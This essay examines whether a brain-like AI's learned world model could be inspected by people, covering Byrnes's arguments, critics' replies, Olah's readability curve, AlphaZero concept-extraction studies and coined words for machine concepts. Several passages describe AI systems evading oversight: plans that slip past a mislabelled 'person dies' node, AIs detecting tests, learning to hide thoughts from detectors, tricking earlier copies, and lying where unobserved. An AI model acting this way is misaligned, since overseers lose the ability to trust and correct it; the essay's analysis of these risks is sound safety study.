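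The evidence for this theory is mostly indirect. Areas of the cortex that handle vision, language and planning look fairly similar, which makes sense if they run much the same algorithm on different inputs. Some researchers also think the cortex doesn't control a newborn's movements. But Byrnes warns that studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether babies imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their own at anything interesting.

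Byrnes's most specific argument concerns granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, and the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. That is less than a fifth of a bit per cell, far too little to specify each cell's connections. Byrnes concludes that the fine wiring is probably random, so whatever receives signals from these cells has to learn what those signals mean.

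Many psychologists disagree. Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists think that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, and Byrnes expects Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs to reject his theory too. If they are right, engineers copying the brain would have to write some of its concepts in by hand, and would know where they were. The dispute matters less for an AI whose designers let it learn everything, since its contents would be unlabelled whichever theory is correct.

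### Ten million nodes without names

In the brain-like AI that Byrnes imagines, programmers would write the learning rule and most of the steering system, but the AI would learn its world model during training. That model would contain everything from the usual colour of tyres, and the exceptions, to hunches about which technique suits a kind of maths problem that nobody can describe. These entries would have no labels because no person had put them in.

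The same limit applies to the genome. A strong desire to have many descendants would presumably have spread through evolution, but the genome cannot attach a desire to the concept of descendants. It doesn't specify which neurons will represent that concept, and some people never form it. A programmer who wants an AI to cure Alzheimer's disease has a similar problem, because the concept is at an unknown place in the learned structure or, early in training, hasn't formed yet.

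Byrnes's 2026 post on artificial superintelligence, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that a very capable brain-like AI would by default be indifferent to people's welfare. In the discussion under the post, a reader, Valentin Forch, suggested using a brain-like system for perception and older, hand-written methods for planning. To show how hard the brain-like system's world model would be to read, Byrnes asked him to suppose that it was an elaborate relative of a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for something and each link shows how strongly one thing implies another. It would have 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion links, such as "NODE 1984357 implies NODE 9238572 with strength 0.16209".

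This link might mean roughly that a certain brand of tyre often goes with a certain style of hubcap, but an inspector couldn't learn that from the model. Each node has 100 outgoing links on average, and if she followed them, she would find only more numbers, as if she were looking up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language she doesn't speak. A plan would be a list of perhaps a few thousand of these nodes. Byrnes asked how anyone could tell whether carrying out such a plan would kill 200 million people.

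He added that a person consults his world model perhaps five times a second and edits it just as often. Byrnes didn't estimate how much work all this would be for an inspector, but his numbers allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a person needs one minute to interpret or check each item and works 2,000 hours a year:

| Task | Number of items | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| Name every node once | 10 million | 83 working years |
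| Check every link once | 1 billion | 8,333 working years |
| Read one plan | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| Check one day's edits | 432,000 | 3.6 working years |

A team of 83 people could do the 83 years of work in one year, and a large AI company could easily afford them. Keeping up with the edits would be harder. Checking the edits of one machine that ran around the clock would take 900 people working eight hours a day, and Byrnes expects millions of machines running at 10 to 100 times the speed of human thought.

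One minute per node is also optimistic, since people who described features in a study by Colin and colleagues did only modestly better than chance. Some nodes might have no short name at all. Byrnes gives the example of a charismatic salesperson who relies on thousands of learned habits that neither he nor anyone watching could easily describe.

Elsewhere in the series, Byrnes compares the inspector's task to using a database dump of the connections in the brain of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, to judge how he is doing in a game. Anyone who knows chess can form an opinion by looking at the board. The dump might contain everything Carlsen knows about the position, but it would be useless to a person who couldn't tell which connections concerned the bishop. Even if the connections were labelled, Carlsen's skill may depend partly on patterns that weaker players don't recognise.

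### Whether a tidier format would help

Byrnes's illustration uses a Bayes net, which people usually find easier to read than a deep network, so the choice of example favors those who expect a learned world model to be readable. In a small textbook Bayes net, "rain" and "sprinkler" both point to "wet pavement", and a reader can see immediately how the model works. If someone deleted the labels, the mathematics would stay the same, but the reader would have no idea what the model was about.

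John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, has argued in a post that deep networks are no less interpretable than models built from logic or probability. One critic accepted everything the post said but thought the conclusion it suggested was completely wrong. The critic's example was a network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, using a method based on waves. In a simple version of this method, 9 and 5 become angles of 270 and 150 degrees on a clock face. They add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. A programmer would just add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 12. The critic pointed out that the wave method is harder to understand than the programmer's even if both are written in Python, an ordinary programming language.

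The example supports part of each position. Translating the wave method into Python doesn't make it as simple as the programmer's method, which fits Wentworth's claim that the format isn't what makes a model readable. But the example also shows that one correct solution can be easier to read than another. A learning rule that tended to find the easier-to-read solutions would produce more readable machines, but nobody has shown that the cortex's rule does this.

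Another participant in the debate rejected the idea that any model simple enough to interpret must be too simple to use. The participant cited large programs that people can read, including the Unity game engine, which models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan, which models light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. These programs show that a useful model of part of the world can be readable, but programmers wrote them and chose the variable names. The participant conceded that getting machines to write such models is the difficult part and that the methods for it are at a very early stage.

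### Too much opacity, whichever system has more

People sometimes tell Byrnes that a brain-like AI's world model would be easier to understand than a language model. In the 2026 revision, he calls this comparison "a red herring", whether or not it is true, but he doesn't claim that the two would be equally opaque. He added the passage after talking to several people who thought that interpretability would be enough to make brain-like AI safe.

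His position is that a brain-like AI would be too opaque for people to rely on reading it. He gives four reasons:

- Some entries in the world model may be impossible for people to understand.
- There would be millions of entries, even if people could understand each one with enough effort.
- The AI would keep learning, so its world model and desires would keep changing.
- A company that kept pausing its AI to study these changes would lose to a less careful competitor.

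Forch said that a brain-like world model should be easier to understand than the alternatives. Byrnes's reply suggests that it would still be too hard to understand. He compared the advantage to being hit by a 100-kilometre asteroid instead of a 150-kilometre one, saying that he would choose the smaller asteroid but that either would kill everyone.

The analogy assumes that both systems are far beyond what people could cope with, which is the point in dispute. Halving the size of the world model would not help much if a team could read only a thousandth of it, but it could help a lot if the team could already read most of it. Byrnes does accept that opacity comes in degrees. He says elsewhere that an AI produced by simulated evolution would be even harder to read than one with a hand-written learning rule, because engineers might not even be able to find its world model.

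The fourth reason, competitive pressure, does not depend on how readable a system is. A regulator could remove much of that pressure by making every company pause for inspection, and Forch proposed an international ban on research into superintelligence. The first three reasons would still apply without competition.

### Reading the world model without the rest

Forch's main reply was that engineers wouldn't have to understand the whole system. A world model predicts what will happen, while a policy chooses what to do. If a single network does both, an inspector may find it hard to tell its predictions from its plans. Engineers who trained the two as separate parts could discard the policy, keep the world model and attach a planning program they had written themselves.

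*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* also considers attaching a hand-written search procedure to an extracted world model. It adds that the world model of a highly reflective AI would contain knowledge of how the AI's own mind works, which people could use to interpret the rest of the AI. But the paper advises against relying on this self-knowledge, since an AI that advanced is probably unsafe to interpret. The AI's account of itself could also be wrong, as people's accounts of their own choices often are.

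Byrnes objected that people can't do much with a world model unless they also learn from success and failure how to use it. If a mathematician tries a proof strategy on a certain type of problem and it fails, he is less likely to try it on the next such problem. Byrnes thinks this kind of learning from reward is essential to acquiring and using every kind of expertise. An AI that had to rely on a fixed planning program might be safe and readable but unable to found a company or develop a new field of science.

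Forch agreed that some learning from reward was necessary, though he counted several of the methods involved as classical planning. He was also content with less ambitious uses, and when Byrnes asked for an important thing such a system could do, he suggested self-driving cars and other robots. This explains part of their disagreement, since a readable world model of traffic would be valuable even if nobody could build a readable AI scientist.

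### Testing a plan by simulation

Forch also suggested that inspectors let the AI's policy act inside its own world model and watch what happens. If the simulated future contained many more deaths than ordinary human behaviour would cause, they could reject the policy. They could also set traps in the simulation that would tempt a badly motivated AI to misbehave.

This would greatly reduce the reading. To evaluate a plan of 3,000 nodes, an inspector would need to recognise only a few nodes that represent outcomes, such as "a person dies". She could look for these with labelled examples, much as she would find "animal" in the mixed machine.

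But the approach relies heavily on those few labels. Another commenter pointed out that a planner searching far ahead can find plans that exploit errors in the world model or in how it represents a concept. Suppose the node labelled "a person dies" tracks reports of deaths instead of deaths themselves. A plan that killed people and prevented the reports would then pass the test. The planner doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, because a search for plans that leave the node inactive will find this one along with the harmless ones.

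Byrnes gave another reason to be sceptical of such tests in reply to a different reader, arguing that a capable AI will be able to tell a test from the real world. Simulating the policy from outside might avoid this, but only if the simulation is realistic enough that the policy behaves as it would in reality. Forch himself observed that any future machine with internet access will know how people think an AI should behave.

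In his last reply, Forch said he thought the plans would have far fewer than 100 high-level states active at any moment, and asked how many things a person can imagine at once. He said inspectors could identify these states by checking which ones stay the same when the input changes slightly. He expected this to be easier than Anthropic's current work on interpreting language models.

The workspace that Gurnee and colleagues found in language models somewhat supports this estimate, since it typically holds only about 25 word patterns at once. But a short list of active concepts can leave out something that controls behaviour, as it did in the model that called a passage French and went on writing in Spanish. An inspector would also need to know what the low-level states were doing.

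It is also unclear what inspectors should do if they find a dangerous plan. Byrnes thinks an interpretability method that can detect scheming would certainly detect it in the kind of AI he expects. If the company deleted the AI and retrained it the same way, it would get the same result. If the company used the detector's signal in training, it might teach the AI to hide its thoughts. Getting the same result again would at least give the company a reason not to deploy the system, which seems more useful than Byrnes allows.

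### Designing for readability and automating the labels

Another reply is that people write the code that generates a world model, even if they couldn't read the finished model. The critic of Wentworth's post argued that it doesn't matter if the model looks inscrutable, as long as its designers can change that code to guarantee that the model has certain properties. For example, the code might ensure that every plan involving people passes through one identifiable part of the model.

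Constraints such as a penalty on energy use can push networks towards units with single meanings, which is some reason for optimism. But those units would still have no names, and there could be ten million of them to interpret. Designers could write a module for "people" themselves and let the AI learn everything else. However, the rest of the world model would still have to learn from unlabelled data, and it might learn about people a second time, since even detective novels and traffic camera footage contain plenty of information about them. To prevent this, designers would need to know which learned concepts concerned people, so they would still have to interpret what the model had learned.

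AI labelling is a more direct answer to Byrnes's numbers. Language models already write descriptions of features in other networks. If one copy of a model could label a node every second, it would finish ten million nodes in about 116 days, and a thousand copies would finish in under three hours. Five copies could keep up with five edits a second. At these assumed speeds, the number of nodes isn't a serious obstacle by itself.

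Accuracy is more of a problem. If 99% of the labels were right, 100,000 nodes would have wrong ones, and a plan of 3,000 nodes would contain about 30 mistakes on average. Most might be harmless, such as confusing two kinds of hubcap. But a planner that searches for ways past the labels would tend to find the mistakes that matter. An automatic labeller would also struggle with the salesperson's habits if they have no description a person could understand.

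Byrnes says that an AI could not read and judge the thoughts of an equally capable AI in real time, and probably couldn't even if it ran a thousand times faster. He gives little argument for this, and the claim seems too strong for labelling thoughts, which can be much easier than judging whether they are wise. He has a better argument against using a chain of AIs, each overseeing a slightly more capable one. The first AI in the chain has to be trustworthy, so engineers would first have to make it safe by some other method.

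One reader of the 2026 post thought that language models might serve as that trustworthy base, since they are already powerful and relatively harmless and could do safety research on the more dangerous systems that come later. Byrnes answered that capable people could do this research now, yet perhaps a thousand times more money and effort goes into making such systems powerful than into making them safe. He saw no reason for this to change if language models did the work. This prediction about priorities doesn't settle whether the labelling would succeed if a company paid for it.

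### A world model that keeps changing

Labels are most useful if they stay correct. An ordinary language model's weights change during training and then stay fixed while people use it, so researchers can spend months studying one version and apply what they learn to every conversation with it. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI's world model would instead keep changing after release, through the same process that changed it before.

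He illustrates this with an AI that expects demand to fall as prices rise and then reads studies in which a minimum wage did not cause unemployment. It works out a subtler view that fits both, and builds on that view. If an inspector had labelled one of its nodes "demand for labour" before this change, the label would still roughly fit, but the node's links would have changed, and predictions based on the old links could be wrong.

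Judging by the numbers in Byrnes's illustration, this would usually happen slowly. If each of the day's 432,000 edits changed a single link, they would affect at most about 0.04% of the billion links, and the great majority of yesterday's labels would still be correct. But one edit might change many links at once, and a few changes could matter far more than the rest, for example if the AI discovered that its overseers never checked a certain kind of file. Inspectors would need a way to find the important edits without reading all of them.

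An AI that could manage with a fixed world model and written notes could avoid the problem, since people can read notes. A commenter on the 2026 post thought that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes disagreed. He imagined people from a century before linear algebra working on it in turn, each for one hour before passing notes to the next. He argued that nobody would get far enough to advance the subject, because absorbing ideas such as eigenvectors and determinants takes much longer than an hour, however good the notes are.

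This is plausible for people, who read slowly. A machine can read a whole book in seconds, so it could do much more in that hour. Byrnes thinks that language models still cope badly with large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material if they have it only as text and have never trained on anything similar. If he is wrong, the most capable AI systems might not need continual changes to their world models, and his third reason would be much weaker.

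A reader of the series suggested that the brain first stores new information temporarily and trains on it later, perhaps during sleep. The reader noted that people who take Rohypnol, a sedative, apparently can't form lasting memories but can still remember a stranger's name for a few minutes. Byrnes thinks that the hippocampus, which is important for memory, changes its connections immediately, though he is unsure of the chemistry. If the reader is right, an artificial cortex could also hold each day's lessons in a temporary store, where inspectors could examine them before the main world model changed. The inspection would still take time, but it would fit naturally into the machine's routine.

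Byrnes discusses another safeguard: keeping an earlier copy of the AI and letting it veto some of the later version's decisions. He considers this reasonable, maybe even good. But the later version might learn to trick the earlier one, or might have changed for the better, in which case the veto would hold it back. The earlier copy would also lack any concepts the later version had learned since.

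### What Byrnes would do instead

Byrnes would use interpretability research as one component of a plan, but he puts more weight on the steering system, which programmers would mostly write themselves and could therefore read. If innate drives explain why most people care about each other, a programmer might be able to write drives with a similar effect. He wants researchers to take on two projects that don't require reading the whole world model: working out how human social instincts operate, and building a field around the design of reward functions, the code that defines what counts as good for an AI.

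The steering system would still need some information about what the AI was thinking. A reader objected to the comparison with Carlsen because the innate part of Carlsen's own brain doesn't understand his chess moves either. In Byrnes's theory, other parts of the brain learn to turn thoughts into a short scorecard of predictions that the steering system can use. The reader suggested that an AI could have a similar scorecard, with predictions about things people understand and care about. Byrnes accepted the point and revised the passage in March 2026. He says an artificial scorecard might include honesty and rule-following, although a program could grade it as well as a person could, and much faster.

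A scorecard would make a few chosen concepts readable but leave millions of others opaque. The scorecard would also be only as good as its training examples. Byrnes warns that when people punish an AI for lying, they can only punish the lies they catch, so the AI may learn to avoid getting caught. An honesty score trained on the same examples could likewise give a high score to any lie that nobody would detect.

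Byrnes has also proposed that researchers build a very large world model that people can read, to help them understand the AI's. It would look like the textbook diagram of rain and sprinklers, but with millions of entries. Engineers could then look for places where the links in the AI's model formed the same pattern as links in the labelled one, and copy the names across. For example, a node with strong links to counterparts of "wheel", "rubber" and "road" would probably mean "tyre". This would work best for concepts that the AI shared with people and linked in the same way. A node with no counterpart in the human model would stay unlabelled.

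## Concepts that people do not have

Copying names from a labelled human model can only work for concepts that people already have. An AI that found new medicines or proved new theorems would probably use concepts that nobody has yet, and its plans could depend on them. In an early example from 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind the move.

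### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who has worked on many of the best-known methods for looking inside neural networks, has a theory of how readability changes as models get stronger. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and warned that the post was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. The theory takes the form of a curve:

| Strength of the model | Its concepts | Readability |
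|---|---|---|
| Very simple, such as a straight line fitted to data | Few and explicit | High |
| Middling | Confused | Low |
| Near human level | Clear and human-like | High |
| Beyond human level | Clear but alien | Falling |

Olah's explanation for the dip is that a middling model lacks the capacity to express the concepts it needs, so it uses others that only roughly match them. A small network might use "furry thing on grass" because it lacks the capacity for "dog". Olah had found that stronger networks tended to have clearer concepts, and that the image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet.

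If the curve is right, people could read AI systems up to about human level, though perhaps not far beyond it. Hubinger suspected that the final fall in readability depends on who is reading, and that a person with enough help from AI might be able to keep reading systems past that point.

The curve gives little support to brain-like AI. It predicts that any capable model near human level will have human-like concepts, so copying the brain would add little. Beyond that level, it predicts concepts that people don't have.

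### More than one scale

The critic in the 2020 forum debate objected that such reasoning ranks all concepts on a single scale, from worse than human to better than human. A system becoming superhuman must at some point have concepts as useful as people's, but they need not be the same ones. Similarly, a hiker climbing from a valley to a summit must pass an altitude of 1,000 metres, but need not go through the village at that altitude.

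The critic suggested constructing such concepts by taking an alien concept that is better than the human one and blurring its edges until the two are equally good. "Bird" could be made worse in the same way, by leaving out ostriches and including platypuses. The defender replied that people lack the better concept because they are short of data, computing power or something else, and that finding the blurred version would take the same resources, so a system with the same shortages wouldn't find it either. This is a good answer for such a system, but an AI may have far more text and a more exact memory than any person, and much less experience of handling things.

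The critic added that even if concepts could be placed on a single scale, a system with a mixture of them would be hard to follow. Some of its concepts might be cruder than people's, some might match and some might be better. Suppose 90% of its concepts are human and a plan uses 20 chosen at random. The chance that a person would know all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If only a third were human, the chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

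Real plans don't use concepts at random, and a reader can often get the gist of a sentence that contains an unfamiliar word. But an inspector may need more than the gist if the unfamiliar part determines who gets hurt.

### Evidence since 2019

Studies of image networks provide little evidence for the rising part of the curve. Zimmermann and colleagues found no newer network easier to read than InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which was Olah's example. Their comparison is unreliable, but a better test by Colin and colleagues also found four foundation models less readable than a supervised network of the same size.

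A believer in the curve could reply that the newest image networks have passed human level and are on the way down. This is hard to check because a network's level varies by task. The defender pointed out in the 2020 debate that networks that sorted standard photographs about as well as people were far worse at other visual tasks. Unless someone defines human level in advance, the curve can fit either a rise or a fall.

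Chess provides better evidence about systems beyond human level. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became much stronger than any person by playing against itself. Its training included no human games and did not reward it for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that many human chess concepts could still be accurately calculated from the program's internal activity. Many of these concepts became detectable during training while its knowledge of openings was also growing quickly.

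Human concepts can therefore remain in a system well past human level, and AlphaZero seems to have added its own concepts to them. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate of how much it added. The researchers fed AlphaZero positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions that its activity covered. In one late layer, its own games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The measure is rough because AlphaZero trained on its own games, so it may simply represent familiar kinds of position in more detail.

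AlphaZero may also have some concepts that are worse than people's. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), cites evidence that adversarial perturbations, small changes designed to cause mistakes, may mislead AlphaZero. If so, AlphaZero has the kind of mixture that the critic described.

### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

People may lack a concept simply because nobody has taught it to them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve the term "alien concepts" for those people couldn't grasp even with effort, translation and good explanations. They conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in an AI's behaviour, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for it. Schut and colleagues' main experiment tests a small part of this conjecture.

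AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. To find concepts that it had learned late, the researchers took two versions of the program and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and looked for a direction **v** in the network's activity that was stronger along the chosen line:

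minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that **v**·**a**⁺ₜ ≥ **v**·**a**⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here **a**⁺ₜ is the activity at step t of the chosen line and **a**⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of a rejected one. Minimising the total size of the weights leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves few units. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the formula as printed, so the working version presumably also requires some minimum difference.

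The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the directions satisfied the constraints 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for strategic themes. Pushing the network's activity along the better directions also helped it solve puzzles on the matching theme, so AlphaZero was using these concepts.

The search for unlabelled concepts produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them:

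- Teachability: the researchers collected positions that exemplified a concept and used them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of such positions. A useful concept should help this student on examples it hasn't seen, and help it more than training on random positions would. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- Novelty: the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always did better. This removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

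Only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters with world championship titles took part. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move:

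| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 puzzles give an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

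The bigger weakness is the lack of a control for the grandmasters. The researchers compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the players may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They could test it by teaching a grandmaster one concept and setting puzzles on another.

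In a puzzle on one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, AlphaZero later sacrifices its queen, which works only because that pawn has moved. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

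Even so, nobody could say exactly what the concept was. The researchers' description mentions exploiting the opponent's weaknesses and improving the placement of pieces, which fits much good chess. They also compared the concept's direction with those of human concepts and found strong links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such links can help explain an unfamiliar concept in familiar terms, but many other plans also involve space and recaptures.

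The concept therefore only partly met the standard for a readable concept. The researchers could find it, and a grandmaster could use it to predict some of AlphaZero's moves, but they couldn't name it precisely. Players who knew the concept also didn't always choose the right move. In the final round, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

The value of these results depends on their purpose. Olah has suggested using AI as a "microscope" that people look inside to learn about the world, without letting it act. For that purpose, finding a few new chess ideas is a success, and missing other concepts does no harm. But those missed concepts matter to an inspector who wants to know what a machine is planning. The filters kept only concepts that a student could learn quickly, so the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people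 could learn. The method also looks only for concepts that lie along a single direction, and it assumes that one concept explains each plan.

### Learning from a more human-like machine

AlphaZero is a very unusual chess player, so people might learn more easily from a machine that thought as they do. In the 2023 version of the study, Schut and colleagues speculate that AlphaZero plays differently partly because human players start from rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which affect the ideas they consider. Human players also get tired and run short of time, so they often prefer a safe move to the best one. AlphaZero had no rules of thumb to start from, and its training did not reward it for winning quickly.

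A brain-like system that kept learning would invent new concepts, but human experts often do this too, and then teach the concepts to others. Students now learn about eigenvectors in weeks, although mathematicians took generations to arrive at them. If a machine used the cortex's learning rule and had roughly human experience, people could probably learn its concepts similarly. This is a reasonable argument for human-like cognition, but it doesn't show that people could read those concepts in the machine itself.

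The argument gets weaker as the machine's experience grows. At 100 times the speed of human thought, the top of Byrnes's range, a machine would gain 50 years of experience in six months. It might come to rely on distinctions that a person would need decades of practice to notice. Companies would also want it to be fast and tireless, and these differences from people may have helped make AlphaZero's ideas hard to learn.

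Nor can human experts teach everything they know, as Byrnes's example of the charismatic salesperson illustrates.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts had no names. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining words for such concepts. They expect even the concepts that people and models seem to share to differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative as a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a separate word, such as "sentiment-M", to remind researchers that it may not match what people mean by sentiment. This seems wise because people readily explain choices they never made.

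They don't think the gap will close as models grow. One meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and a superhuman system will know how to do things that people can't. They accept that a long description in existing words might be enough for any one concept. But without the word "house", someone would have to describe a house every time she mentioned one, which would make conversation difficult, and she couldn't form words such as "houseboat".

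Their demonstration uses Gemma, a language model from Google. Such a model turns every word in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and trained only its list, **e**, on requests that contained the word, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one:

choose **e** to minimise the average of loss(request, preferred answer, rejected answer).

The loss falls as the model learns to favour the preferred answer, so the word comes to mean whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones. The rest of the model stays frozen, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

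Hewitt and colleagues taught Gemma two human concepts in this way. When asked to "ensure" that an answer had a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test requests. It complied much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure". They trained another word to mean variety, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally favours 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses include a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time, while ten random guesses would include it 69% of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

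Only the third word taught people a concept from the machine. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each request, and the researchers trained a word, "good-M", on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good-M", but refused and warned about hazardous ingredients when they asked for one that was "extremely not good-M". It scored answers of the first kind 3.8 out of 5 on average, and answers of the second kind 3.2. People could learn from this that refusals were often among the answers Gemma scored lowest.

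But the researchers already knew they were looking for Gemma's idea of a good answer, so they didn't discover a concept that nobody had thought of. People can also use a word to control a model without knowing what the word means, just as a driver can use a button marked "ESC" without knowing what it does to the brakes. Hewitt and colleagues recognise that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it. Someone would still have to teach people the meaning, perhaps with examples like the grandmasters' puzzles.

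### Keeping up with a machine that invents concepts every day

Researchers applied both methods to systems that had stopped changing, whereas a brain-like AI would go on learning during use. A new word is reliable because the rest of the model is frozen. If the rest of the model changed, the same list of numbers might mean something else, and researchers would have to test the word again and perhaps retrain it.

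Finding new concepts might be the easier part. Hubinger describes work on "model diffing", which compares two models to see how their concepts differ. Schut and colleagues similarly looked for positions that two versions of AlphaZero handled differently. Computers could run such comparisons every night. Schut and colleagues' method also often needed as few as ten examples to find the direction for a type of chess piece.

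Teaching people would take much longer. If one in 10,000 of the 432,000 daily edits in Byrnes's illustration created a new concept, there would be about 43 new concepts a day. In the chess study, each concept required 12 sessions with a puzzle, with four before the teaching, four using AlphaZero's analysis and four afterwards. At half an hour per session, each concept would take six hours. Keeping up would take about 32 people working eight hours a day, and each person would learn only one or two of the day's concepts. The grandmasters still missed about half of the puzzles after their lessons.

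These people would also have to be experts. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because the concepts were more likely to be just within their reach. If a machine worked on medicine, law and engineering, learning its concepts would require top specialists in each field. New concepts also often build on earlier ones, so someone who hadn't understood one concept might be unable to understand the next.

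Inspectors could concentrate on learning the concepts that appear in important plans, and AI assistants could learn the others and explain them when necessary, which is roughly what Hubinger had in mind. People would then depend on the assistants' explanations and would need some other reason to trust them. If a company could detect when its machine was using a new concept, it could instead forbid the machine to act on that concept until a person had learned it. The machine's useful knowledge would then grow only as fast as people could learn.
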